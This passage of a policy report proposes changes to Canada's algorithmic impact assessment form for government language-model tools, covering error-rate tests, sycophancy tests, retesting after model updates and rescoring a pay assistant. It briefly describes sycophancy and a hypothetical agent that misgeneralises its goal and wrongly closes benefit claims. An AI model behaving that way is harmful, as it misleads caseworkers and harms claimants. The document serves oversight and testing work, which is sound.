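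Kaplan found that most of the noise came from variation in the tested model rather than the model grading it, so a department with a little more money should usually spend it on more questions before a better grader. Six rewordings of one question don't count as six questions, because the answers tend to be right or wrong together.

Offices that give similar advice could also share a question set and split the work of keeping it current. Each would still need to test its own product with some questions about its own rules. An office that can manage only 50 questions will miss a three-point fall in accuracy, but it would probably notice a drop to 76%. It could use those 50 to check for the mistakes that would hurt claimants most, such as a wrong deadline, and investigate every new failure without waiting for the total to become statistically significant.

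## How the questionnaires could be revised

A department could measure its assistant's errors, sycophancy and drift and still not know whether it has the authority to use the assistant. In its filing for the pay assistant, Public Services and Procurement Canada answered that the project would need new policy authority, that its clients were particularly vulnerable, and that they would have no recourse process for challenging a decision. Testing the model could not have revealed any of this. In its filing for a tool that sorts work permit applications, Canada's immigration department explained that refused applicants have 90 days to re-apply and can go to the Federal Court, an answer that does not depend on the tool's accuracy.

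| What a department needs to know | Can a form answer it? | Can a test answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it has authority to use the system | Yes | No |
| Whether people can challenge the result | Yes | No |
| Who could suffer harm, and whether staff could reverse it | Yes, as an estimate | Only whether errors are more common for some groups |
| How often the output is false | Only if someone has measured it | Yes |
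| Whether a caseworker's opinion changes the output | Only if someone has measured it | Yes |
| Whether a new version answers differently | Only if someone has measured it | Yes, if the department kept the old answers |

The revisions below add test results to the form, alongside the answers about law and harm. They use Canada's form because it has a score that can be changed. The draft wording and suggested points are new, but several of the ideas have precedents.

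Adding a scored question is technically easy. According to the Government of Canada's notes for the tool's programmers, the questions and answers are in one file, and each answer's label includes its points, so "item1-3" is worth three. Deciding how many points an answer deserves is harder. The World Privacy Forum reports that officials judge each question's importance relative to the others, and that they have adjusted the scoring as they added questions.

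### Identifying language models

The current form's examples of "generative" models are two statistical sorting methods, so the answer doesn't separate a chatbot from a spam filter. A replacement could go at the start of the form:

> Does any part of the system generate new text, images, sound or computer code? Answer "yes" for chatbots and for tools that draft letters or summarise files in new wording, including products built on models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. Answer "no" for tools that only sort cases, predict a number or choose which existing notice to display. If yes, give the model's developer, name and version.

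This definition depends on what the system produces, so it should still apply when the technology changes. The answer would add no points to the score, because a language model isn't dangerous in every use. Only teams that answer "yes" would see the extra questions described below, so a team with a simple sorting tool would never have to read them.

A team may not know that its supplier has put a language model in an ordinary office product. The questionnaire should require the team to ask the supplier, since it has little reason to do so under the current rule for unknown answers.

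### Counting unknown answers as risks

Departments must currently choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. For risk questions, this should be reversed:

> If you don't know the answer to a risk question, select "unknown". The tool will calculate your score twice, once with the lowest option for every unknown answer and once with the highest. Before launch, the higher score sets your impact level. If you answer "unknown" to a question about a safeguard, it counts as "no".

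Showing both scores would help a team at the design stage, since the team could use a wide gap between them to identify which facts are worth finding out before launch.

The rule would disadvantage small departments, which have little power to make a large supplier answer. Two departments could rent the same product and get different levels because one had a better contract. But a department that can't find out whether a supplier trains its model on officers' conversations faces more risk than one that can. Central purchasing officials could also get the answers once for all departments.

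Some teams would guess rather than admit they don't know. Requiring a source for each answer, such as a contract clause or an email from the supplier, would make guessing riskier for them.

### A measured error rate

At least one Canadian team has reported its model's accuracy on the form, although no question requires it. In the Government of Canada filing for the Employment Insurance workload tool, the team wrote that its model correctly identifies claims with no change in benefits 90% of the time. The team also described the worst case, in which the model marks a claim as unchanged when the claimant is owed more.

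The figure is ambiguous, however. It could mean that 90% of the claims the model marks as unchanged really are unchanged, which would leave one in ten wrongly marked. Or it could mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, which tells us nothing about how many of the others it marks by mistake. A useful question has to fix the denominator:

> How many cases from your own work did you use to test this version? In how many outputs did a reviewer find (a) a false or unsupported statement, (b) an omission that could change the decision, or (c) no usable answer? Before the test, what error rate did you decide was acceptable, and why?

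The tool could then calculate a 95% confidence interval. A department would get no points if the top of the interval was below its limit, and four points if the top was above the limit or if there was no test. The form already gives four points for using personal information.

The form should also set a minimum number of test cases. As a rule of thumb, if a test of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. The error rate could therefore still be as high as 6% after 50 cases without an error, 1.5% after 200, and 0.6% after 500. Reasonable minimums might be 50 cases at Level I, 200 at Level II and 500 at Levels III and IV, based on the level from the design stage.

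No single limit would suit every use. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), from a Singaporean project on testing AI applications, notes that very little hallucination may be acceptable in a healthcare application compared with an internal staff helpdesk.

A department that sets its own limit could choose a lenient one. At Level II and above, peer reviewers could object, since they review an assessment's supporting documents and technical soundness, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025). Publication would also help, because a department that accepts a 10% error rate for disability claims would have to defend it publicly.

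### A result for sycophancy

None of the government forms covered earlier has a question about sycophancy, so this one has to borrow from research:

> Can users type their own words into the system? If so, choose at least 50 past cases. Run each case three times, twice with a neutral request and once with a request that includes an opinion about the result. How many outputs in each run left out a fact that could change the decision?

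The second neutral run is there to measure chance variation. A tool without a text box would be exempt.

Researchers haven't agreed on a pass mark, so any threshold written now would be arbitrary. For the first two years, the form could give four points for a missing test and none for a completed one, whatever the result. A sycophantic assistant would then score the same as a sound one, which is a defect. But departments would have to publish their counts, and after a few dozen filings, officials would have some basis for a threshold.

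### Supplier evidence and limits on actions

A question such as "Has the model learned the wrong goal?" would be useless, because no department could answer it truthfully. Departments do know what a system is able to do, and they can ask the supplier what it tested:

> List every action the system can take without a person's approval, such as sending a letter, changing a record or stopping a payment. For each action, explain how staff can reverse it and give its daily limit. Attach the developer's test report for the version you use. Does the report cover sycophancy and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions?

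A system that takes no actions would get no points, one whose actions staff can reverse within a day would get two, and any other would get four. The invented agent that closes duplicate benefit claims has wrongly learned to treat a shared address as proof of a duplicate. If it were limited to 20 closures a day and someone read the log each morning, it might harm 20 claimants before anyone noticed. Without a limit, it could close every shared-address claim in the system overnight.

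This still wouldn't meet the third condition of the three-part test, because restricting actions limits the damage from a wrong goal but doesn't detect the goal. A supplier's report is also weak evidence on its own. The question is still worth including, because the alternatives are to ask one that nobody can answer or to ask none.

Some suppliers may not allow enough testing. On its page about the form, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to ask their lawyers whether a licence limits their ability to test a proprietary system. Departments should ask before they sign the contract, and the contract should give them the right to test the system and to receive advance notice of new versions.

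### Reopening the assessment when the model changes

Canadian departments must update an assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. The secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many clients or operate in a rapidly changing environment. Many rented language models would qualify, but a new model version isn't among the listed triggers. A rule could name it:

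> Record the model version, the standing instructions, the settings and the date of the document collection. If any of these changes, rerun your tests before staff use the new version, or within five working days if the supplier gave no notice. If the error rate is above your limit, suspend the affected use and complete the assessment again.

The nearest precedent is the US requirement to plan for reassessing a system after a "significant modification", but an agency may have to test the system to know whether one has occurred. Under this revision, the agency would test the system whenever the version changes, then use the result to decide whether to reopen the form.

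Suppliers change their products often, and a department that updates its documents every week can't run 200 questions each time. It could run a short set after a routine document update and keep the full set for a new model, new instructions or a bad result on the short one.

### Credit for safeguards only with evidence

At present a department has to be ready to show evidence for its answers if someone requests it. The revised form could require the evidence up front:

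> For each "yes", attach or link to evidence of the safeguard in operation, such as a change log page or a test result. A "yes" without evidence earns no points.

Some evidence can't be made public. For example, the immigration department withheld the rules of its work permit tool and the spreadsheets it gives officers, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Peer reviewers could confirm that confidential evidence exists and check it. Level I systems have no peer reviewer, so someone at the secretariat would have to check a sample.

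A simpler reform would be to abolish the 15% discount. The secretariat already holds that a system's impact level doesn't change when a department carries out the safeguards that level requires, and other safeguards arguably shouldn't change it either. Departments would lose an incentive to adopt audit trails and appeals, but the directive could require those directly.

### Levels for general chat tools

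A chat tool has no single impact level, because a caseworker can use it for a birthday message and then for a disability claim. Its assessment should therefore follow the tasks:

> List the tasks for which staff may use this tool. A task that contributes to an administrative decision needs its own impact level. Every three months, review a random sample of at least 300 prompts, with names removed. If the sample includes a task that isn't on the list, assess it or tell staff to stop using the tool for it.

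If 1% of prompts are for an unlisted task, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample of 50 would probably include none.

Canada's directive is already broad enough for this. According to the Government of Canada, it covers a system that supports a decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. The new rule would add a regular occasion to notice such a use. The US veterans' department had no such occasion when its clinicians began using office chat tools to write medical notes.

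Staff who dislike having their prompts read may switch to tools their employer can't see. Most generative AI use in Ontario's public service was already on unapproved sites. Reviewers should therefore record tasks rather than names, and managers shouldn't use the sampled prompts for discipline.

### Published results and an error log

The last addition concerns what happens after launch:

The questionnaires could require agencies to publish their test results with the assessment. Every three months, agencies would then publish the number of outputs checked, the number with errors, the model version, how staff found each serious error, and whether that error affected a decision.

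data.govt.nz's *Algorithm impact assessment questionnaire*, from the New Zealand government, has a question about who is responsible for addressing errors, failures or unexpected outputs. This is a useful start, but naming a responsible person doesn't create a record of what went wrong.

An error log can put honest departments at a disadvantage, because one that checks 1,000 summaries and reports 30 errors may look worse in a newspaper than one that checks none and reports none. Publishing the number of outputs checked makes reporters less likely to misread that comparison, though some still will.

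| Revision | Failure it addresses | Precedent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry question | All four, by opening the extra questions | Britain's transparency template has fields for a model's name and version | A few minutes |
| Unknown answers count as risks | All four | None | Time spent questioning suppliers |
| Error rate | Hallucination | The Dutch assessment covers how often an algorithm is wrong | About 84 hours for 200 cases |
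| Opinion test | Sycophancy | Academic tests only | About 25 hours for 50 files |
| Supplier evidence and limits on actions | Goal misgeneralization, by limiting the damage | None | Contract negotiations |
| Retest after a change | Drift | US rule on significant modifications | About 17 hours for each full rerun |
| Evidence for safeguards | Any failure that a claimed safeguard should catch | Canada's rule on evidence upon request | Collecting and redacting documents |
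| Levels by task | All four, in uses nobody has assessed | Scope of Canada's directive | Reading 300 prompts a quarter |
| Results and error log | Mainly hallucination and drift | New Zealand's question on responsibility for errors | Regular upkeep |

The hours are rough estimates, based on the assumption that two experts each spend ten minutes on every reference answer, and that a marker needs five minutes for each answer and ten for each summary.

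### Rescoring the pay assistant

The pay assistant's published answers can be used to check whether these rules would change a real system's level. The department used version 0.10.0 of the form, which had different maximum scores from the current version. An earlier copy of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool page gives maximums of 126 points for raw impact and 46 for safeguards.

That copy doesn't name a version, but its figures fit the published filings. The Employment Insurance workload tool got Level I on version 0.10.0 with a raw score of 30, which is 24% of 126. A tool would need 37 of the 46 points to get the safeguards discount. The pay assistant got it with 37 points in its earlier filing and 38 in its later one, while the work permit tool had 35 and didn't.

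The assistant's final score, as filed, is 46, or 37% of the maximum. Level III starts at 64 or 65 points, depending on how the tool rounds.

Three of the revisions apply directly:

- **Evidence for safeguards.** The department published answers from the design phase, so most of its safeguards were promises. The assistant would lose the discount if only two of its 38 points lacked evidence.
- **Unknown answers.** The team answered that the algorithm wasn't a trade secret and wouldn't be hard to explain. If the assistant runs on a rented language model, the team probably couldn't know enough to support either answer. Changing both to the riskier option adds six points, the maximum for that part of the form.
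- **Missing tests.** The filing has no error rate and no test for sycophancy. At four points each, these gaps add eight points. The assistant takes no actions itself, so it gets no points for actions.

| Rules applied | Raw score | Discount | Final score | Share of 126 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as filed) | 54 | Yes | 46 | 37% | II |
| Evidence for safeguards | 54 | No | 54 | 43% | II |
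| Unknown answers | 60 | Yes | 51 | 40% | II |
| Missing tests | 62 | Yes | 53 | 42% | II |
| Evidence and unknown answers | 60 | No | 60 | 48% | II |
| Evidence and missing tests | 62 | No | 62 | 49% | II |
| Unknown answers and missing tests | 68 | Yes | 58 | 46% | II |
| All three | 68 | No | 68 | 54% | III |

The assistant moves to Level III only when all three rules are applied together, and then by only a few points. The result also depends on keeping the maximum score at 126. If the three new scored questions raised the maximum by 12 points, a score of 68 would be 49% of it and the assistant would stay at Level II.

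A single doubtful answer can affect the score as much as a new rule. The pay assistant's team answered that the same part of the organisation developed and uses the tool. But a data modernization team completed the form and listed the Pay Administration Branch among those it would consult, while compensation agents use the tool. In the work permit filing, answering that the developers and users were in different parts of the organisation added four points. With those four points and the rules on evidence and unknown answers, the pay assistant would score 64, on the border of Level III, without any new test questions.

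### A condition for launch

An agent already makes each decision, so moving the assistant to Level III would mainly add more staff training and the top official's approval. It would not require anyone to measure how often the assistant is wrong.

Points are therefore a poor way to make departments test, as Ontario's approval of inaccurate AI scribes showed. A condition that other answers can't offset would work better:

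> A system that writes text for use in an administrative decision may not enter production at any impact level until the department has published the system's error rate on the department's own task. The upper end of the 95% interval for that rate must be below either the department's limit or the current process's error rate on the same cases.

The second option matters because the current process may be worse than the chatbot. Canada Revenue Agency staff got general tax questions wrong so often that a strict limit could keep out a chatbot that gave taxpayers much better answers. The 2025 form already has questions about a programme's current performance and the expected improvement, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's text of the changes. A department could put the comparison there.

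Under this condition, the four points for a missing error rate would matter only at the design stage, as a warning that the team still has work to do.

### Leaving the forms alone

Governments could instead keep the forms as they are and require tests under a separate rule. The forms would stay short, and specialists could update the tests without amending a legal questionnaire. The rule could also cover tools the forms don't cover, such as a public chatbot that makes no administrative decisions.

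Much of the guidance for such a rule already exists. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile lists "confabulation" (hallucination) among 12 risks and suggests actions for each. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, from January 2026. The guide covers choosing ready-made tests, running them and reporting the results, and its intended readers include organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective. It has also published a statistical method for stating the uncertainty in a model's score, which it tried on 22 models and three common tests.

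A benefits office needs tests of its own task, which ready-made tests rarely cover. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released as a draft for comment in August, comes closer to meeting that need. It presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's goals. Like the Canadian form, it leaves the choice of what to measure to the organisation, so an office that has never heard of sycophancy could follow the method and still not test for it.

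Australia's AI technical standard, published in 2025, covers government systems from design and testing to monitoring and retirement. Tests done under it could inform the likelihood ratings in Australia's impact assessment tool.

Singapore's guidance is the most practical for a language model application. The Starter Kit from IMDA, the country's infocomm and media regulator, covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to make the application misbehave. It tests the whole application instead of the model alone, so it can catch a retrieval fault that a general test of the model would miss. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* describes an earlier version with four risks and says that Singapore's cyber security and government technology agencies, which have tested AI for other agencies, contributed to it.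 NIST (2025) reports on its own pilot programme, which also tests complete applications.

IMDA's five risks don't include sycophancy or drift. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has similar gaps. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The guidance excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as sycophancy tests. It also omits most issues specific to testing agents, and doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results.

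The network's advice is still useful for measuring an error rate. It recommends that evaluators define exactly what they want to measure, make the test resemble real use, and check automatic marking against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators who automate marking can drift towards measuring whatever a machine can easily mark. In a benefits office, they might count wrong dates but ignore a missing doctor's letter.

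These documents could supply methods for measuring the error rate, but a department would also need the paired-prompt and repeat tests. Most of the guidance is voluntary. A government could make it compulsory, but Canada's directive already requires testing separately from the form, and the pay assistant's filing still has no error rate. Another separate duty could also leave the error rate unreported unless the government requires departments to report a number, gives them a place to publish it and sets a consequence for a bad one.

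The form should contain only the few questions whose answers affect a launch, and a separate standard should explain how to run the tests. Officials could then improve the paired-prompt method every year without changing the form.

### Burden

Version 0.10.0 of the form took at least 35 minutes to complete, according to the Government of Canada. By the estimates above, a first test of error rate and sycophancy would take about 109 hours, or nearly three weeks of one person's time. Departments facing that much work might not file, or might argue that their tools fall outside the directive.

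But few systems would need all of this work. The World Privacy Forum found that Canadian departments had published only 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for immigration systems. Most of the new questions would apply only to tools that generate content. Departments with similar tools could also share test questions. A Level I system could start with 50 cases, which would take about 21 hours by the same estimates.

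Three weeks of testing is a small part of the work on a tool that will write thousands of summaries about people's benefits, but it may be too much for a trial with five caseworkers. A time-limited trial could use the small test if an officer reads every full file and the exemption ends on a fixed date.

### Gaming

A team that writes its own test could get an excellent result by choosing routine cases and leaving out rare ones, such as a widow who has lived abroad. Someone outside the team should therefore draw the cases at random from recent files and add a fixed number of rare ones. A peer reviewer could also replace 20 of the questions without warning and compare the scores.

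Suppliers can also cheat, or benefit unintentionally from leaked test questions. If the questions reach a model's training data, the model may score higher than it would on new cases. The international network recommends keeping questions or answers private, which conflicts with a government's wish to publish. A department could publish its results, its marking rules and ten sample questions, then retire those ten from the test.

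NIST has begun testing models on data that their developers can't see. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the programme's first tests are of image analysis, so it doesn't yet offer much to an office that uses a language model to summarise letters. A government could run a similar service for its own departments, with one team keeping private test questions for common tasks.

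### Tier inflation

If unknown answers and missing tests add points, many language models could end up at Level III, including harmless ones. Top officials would then have to approve dozens of tools and might stop reading the files. If nearly every tool were at Level III, the level would no longer help anyone decide which ones to review first.

This risk seems modest at the proposed weights, since it took three rules to change the pay assistant's level. A team can also remove most of the extra points by running the tests and getting answers from its supplier. The remaining points would go to systems that have poor results, work in ways nobody has explained or take actions that are hard to reverse, and these are reasonable grounds for a higher level.

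A badly designed revision could also cause the opposite problem, lowering a system's impact level when it shouldn't. Take the earlier example of a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169 points, or Level III. Suppose officials added three questions worth four points each, raising the maximum to 181. A department that passed all three tests would still score 90, but that is just under 50% of 181, so the system would drop to Level II even though the stakes for claimants were the same.

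Officials can prevent this by keeping the maximum at 169, adding the new points on top of the existing score, and capping the total at 100%. A system that tests well would then avoid extra points but keep any it received for sensitive data or serious harm.
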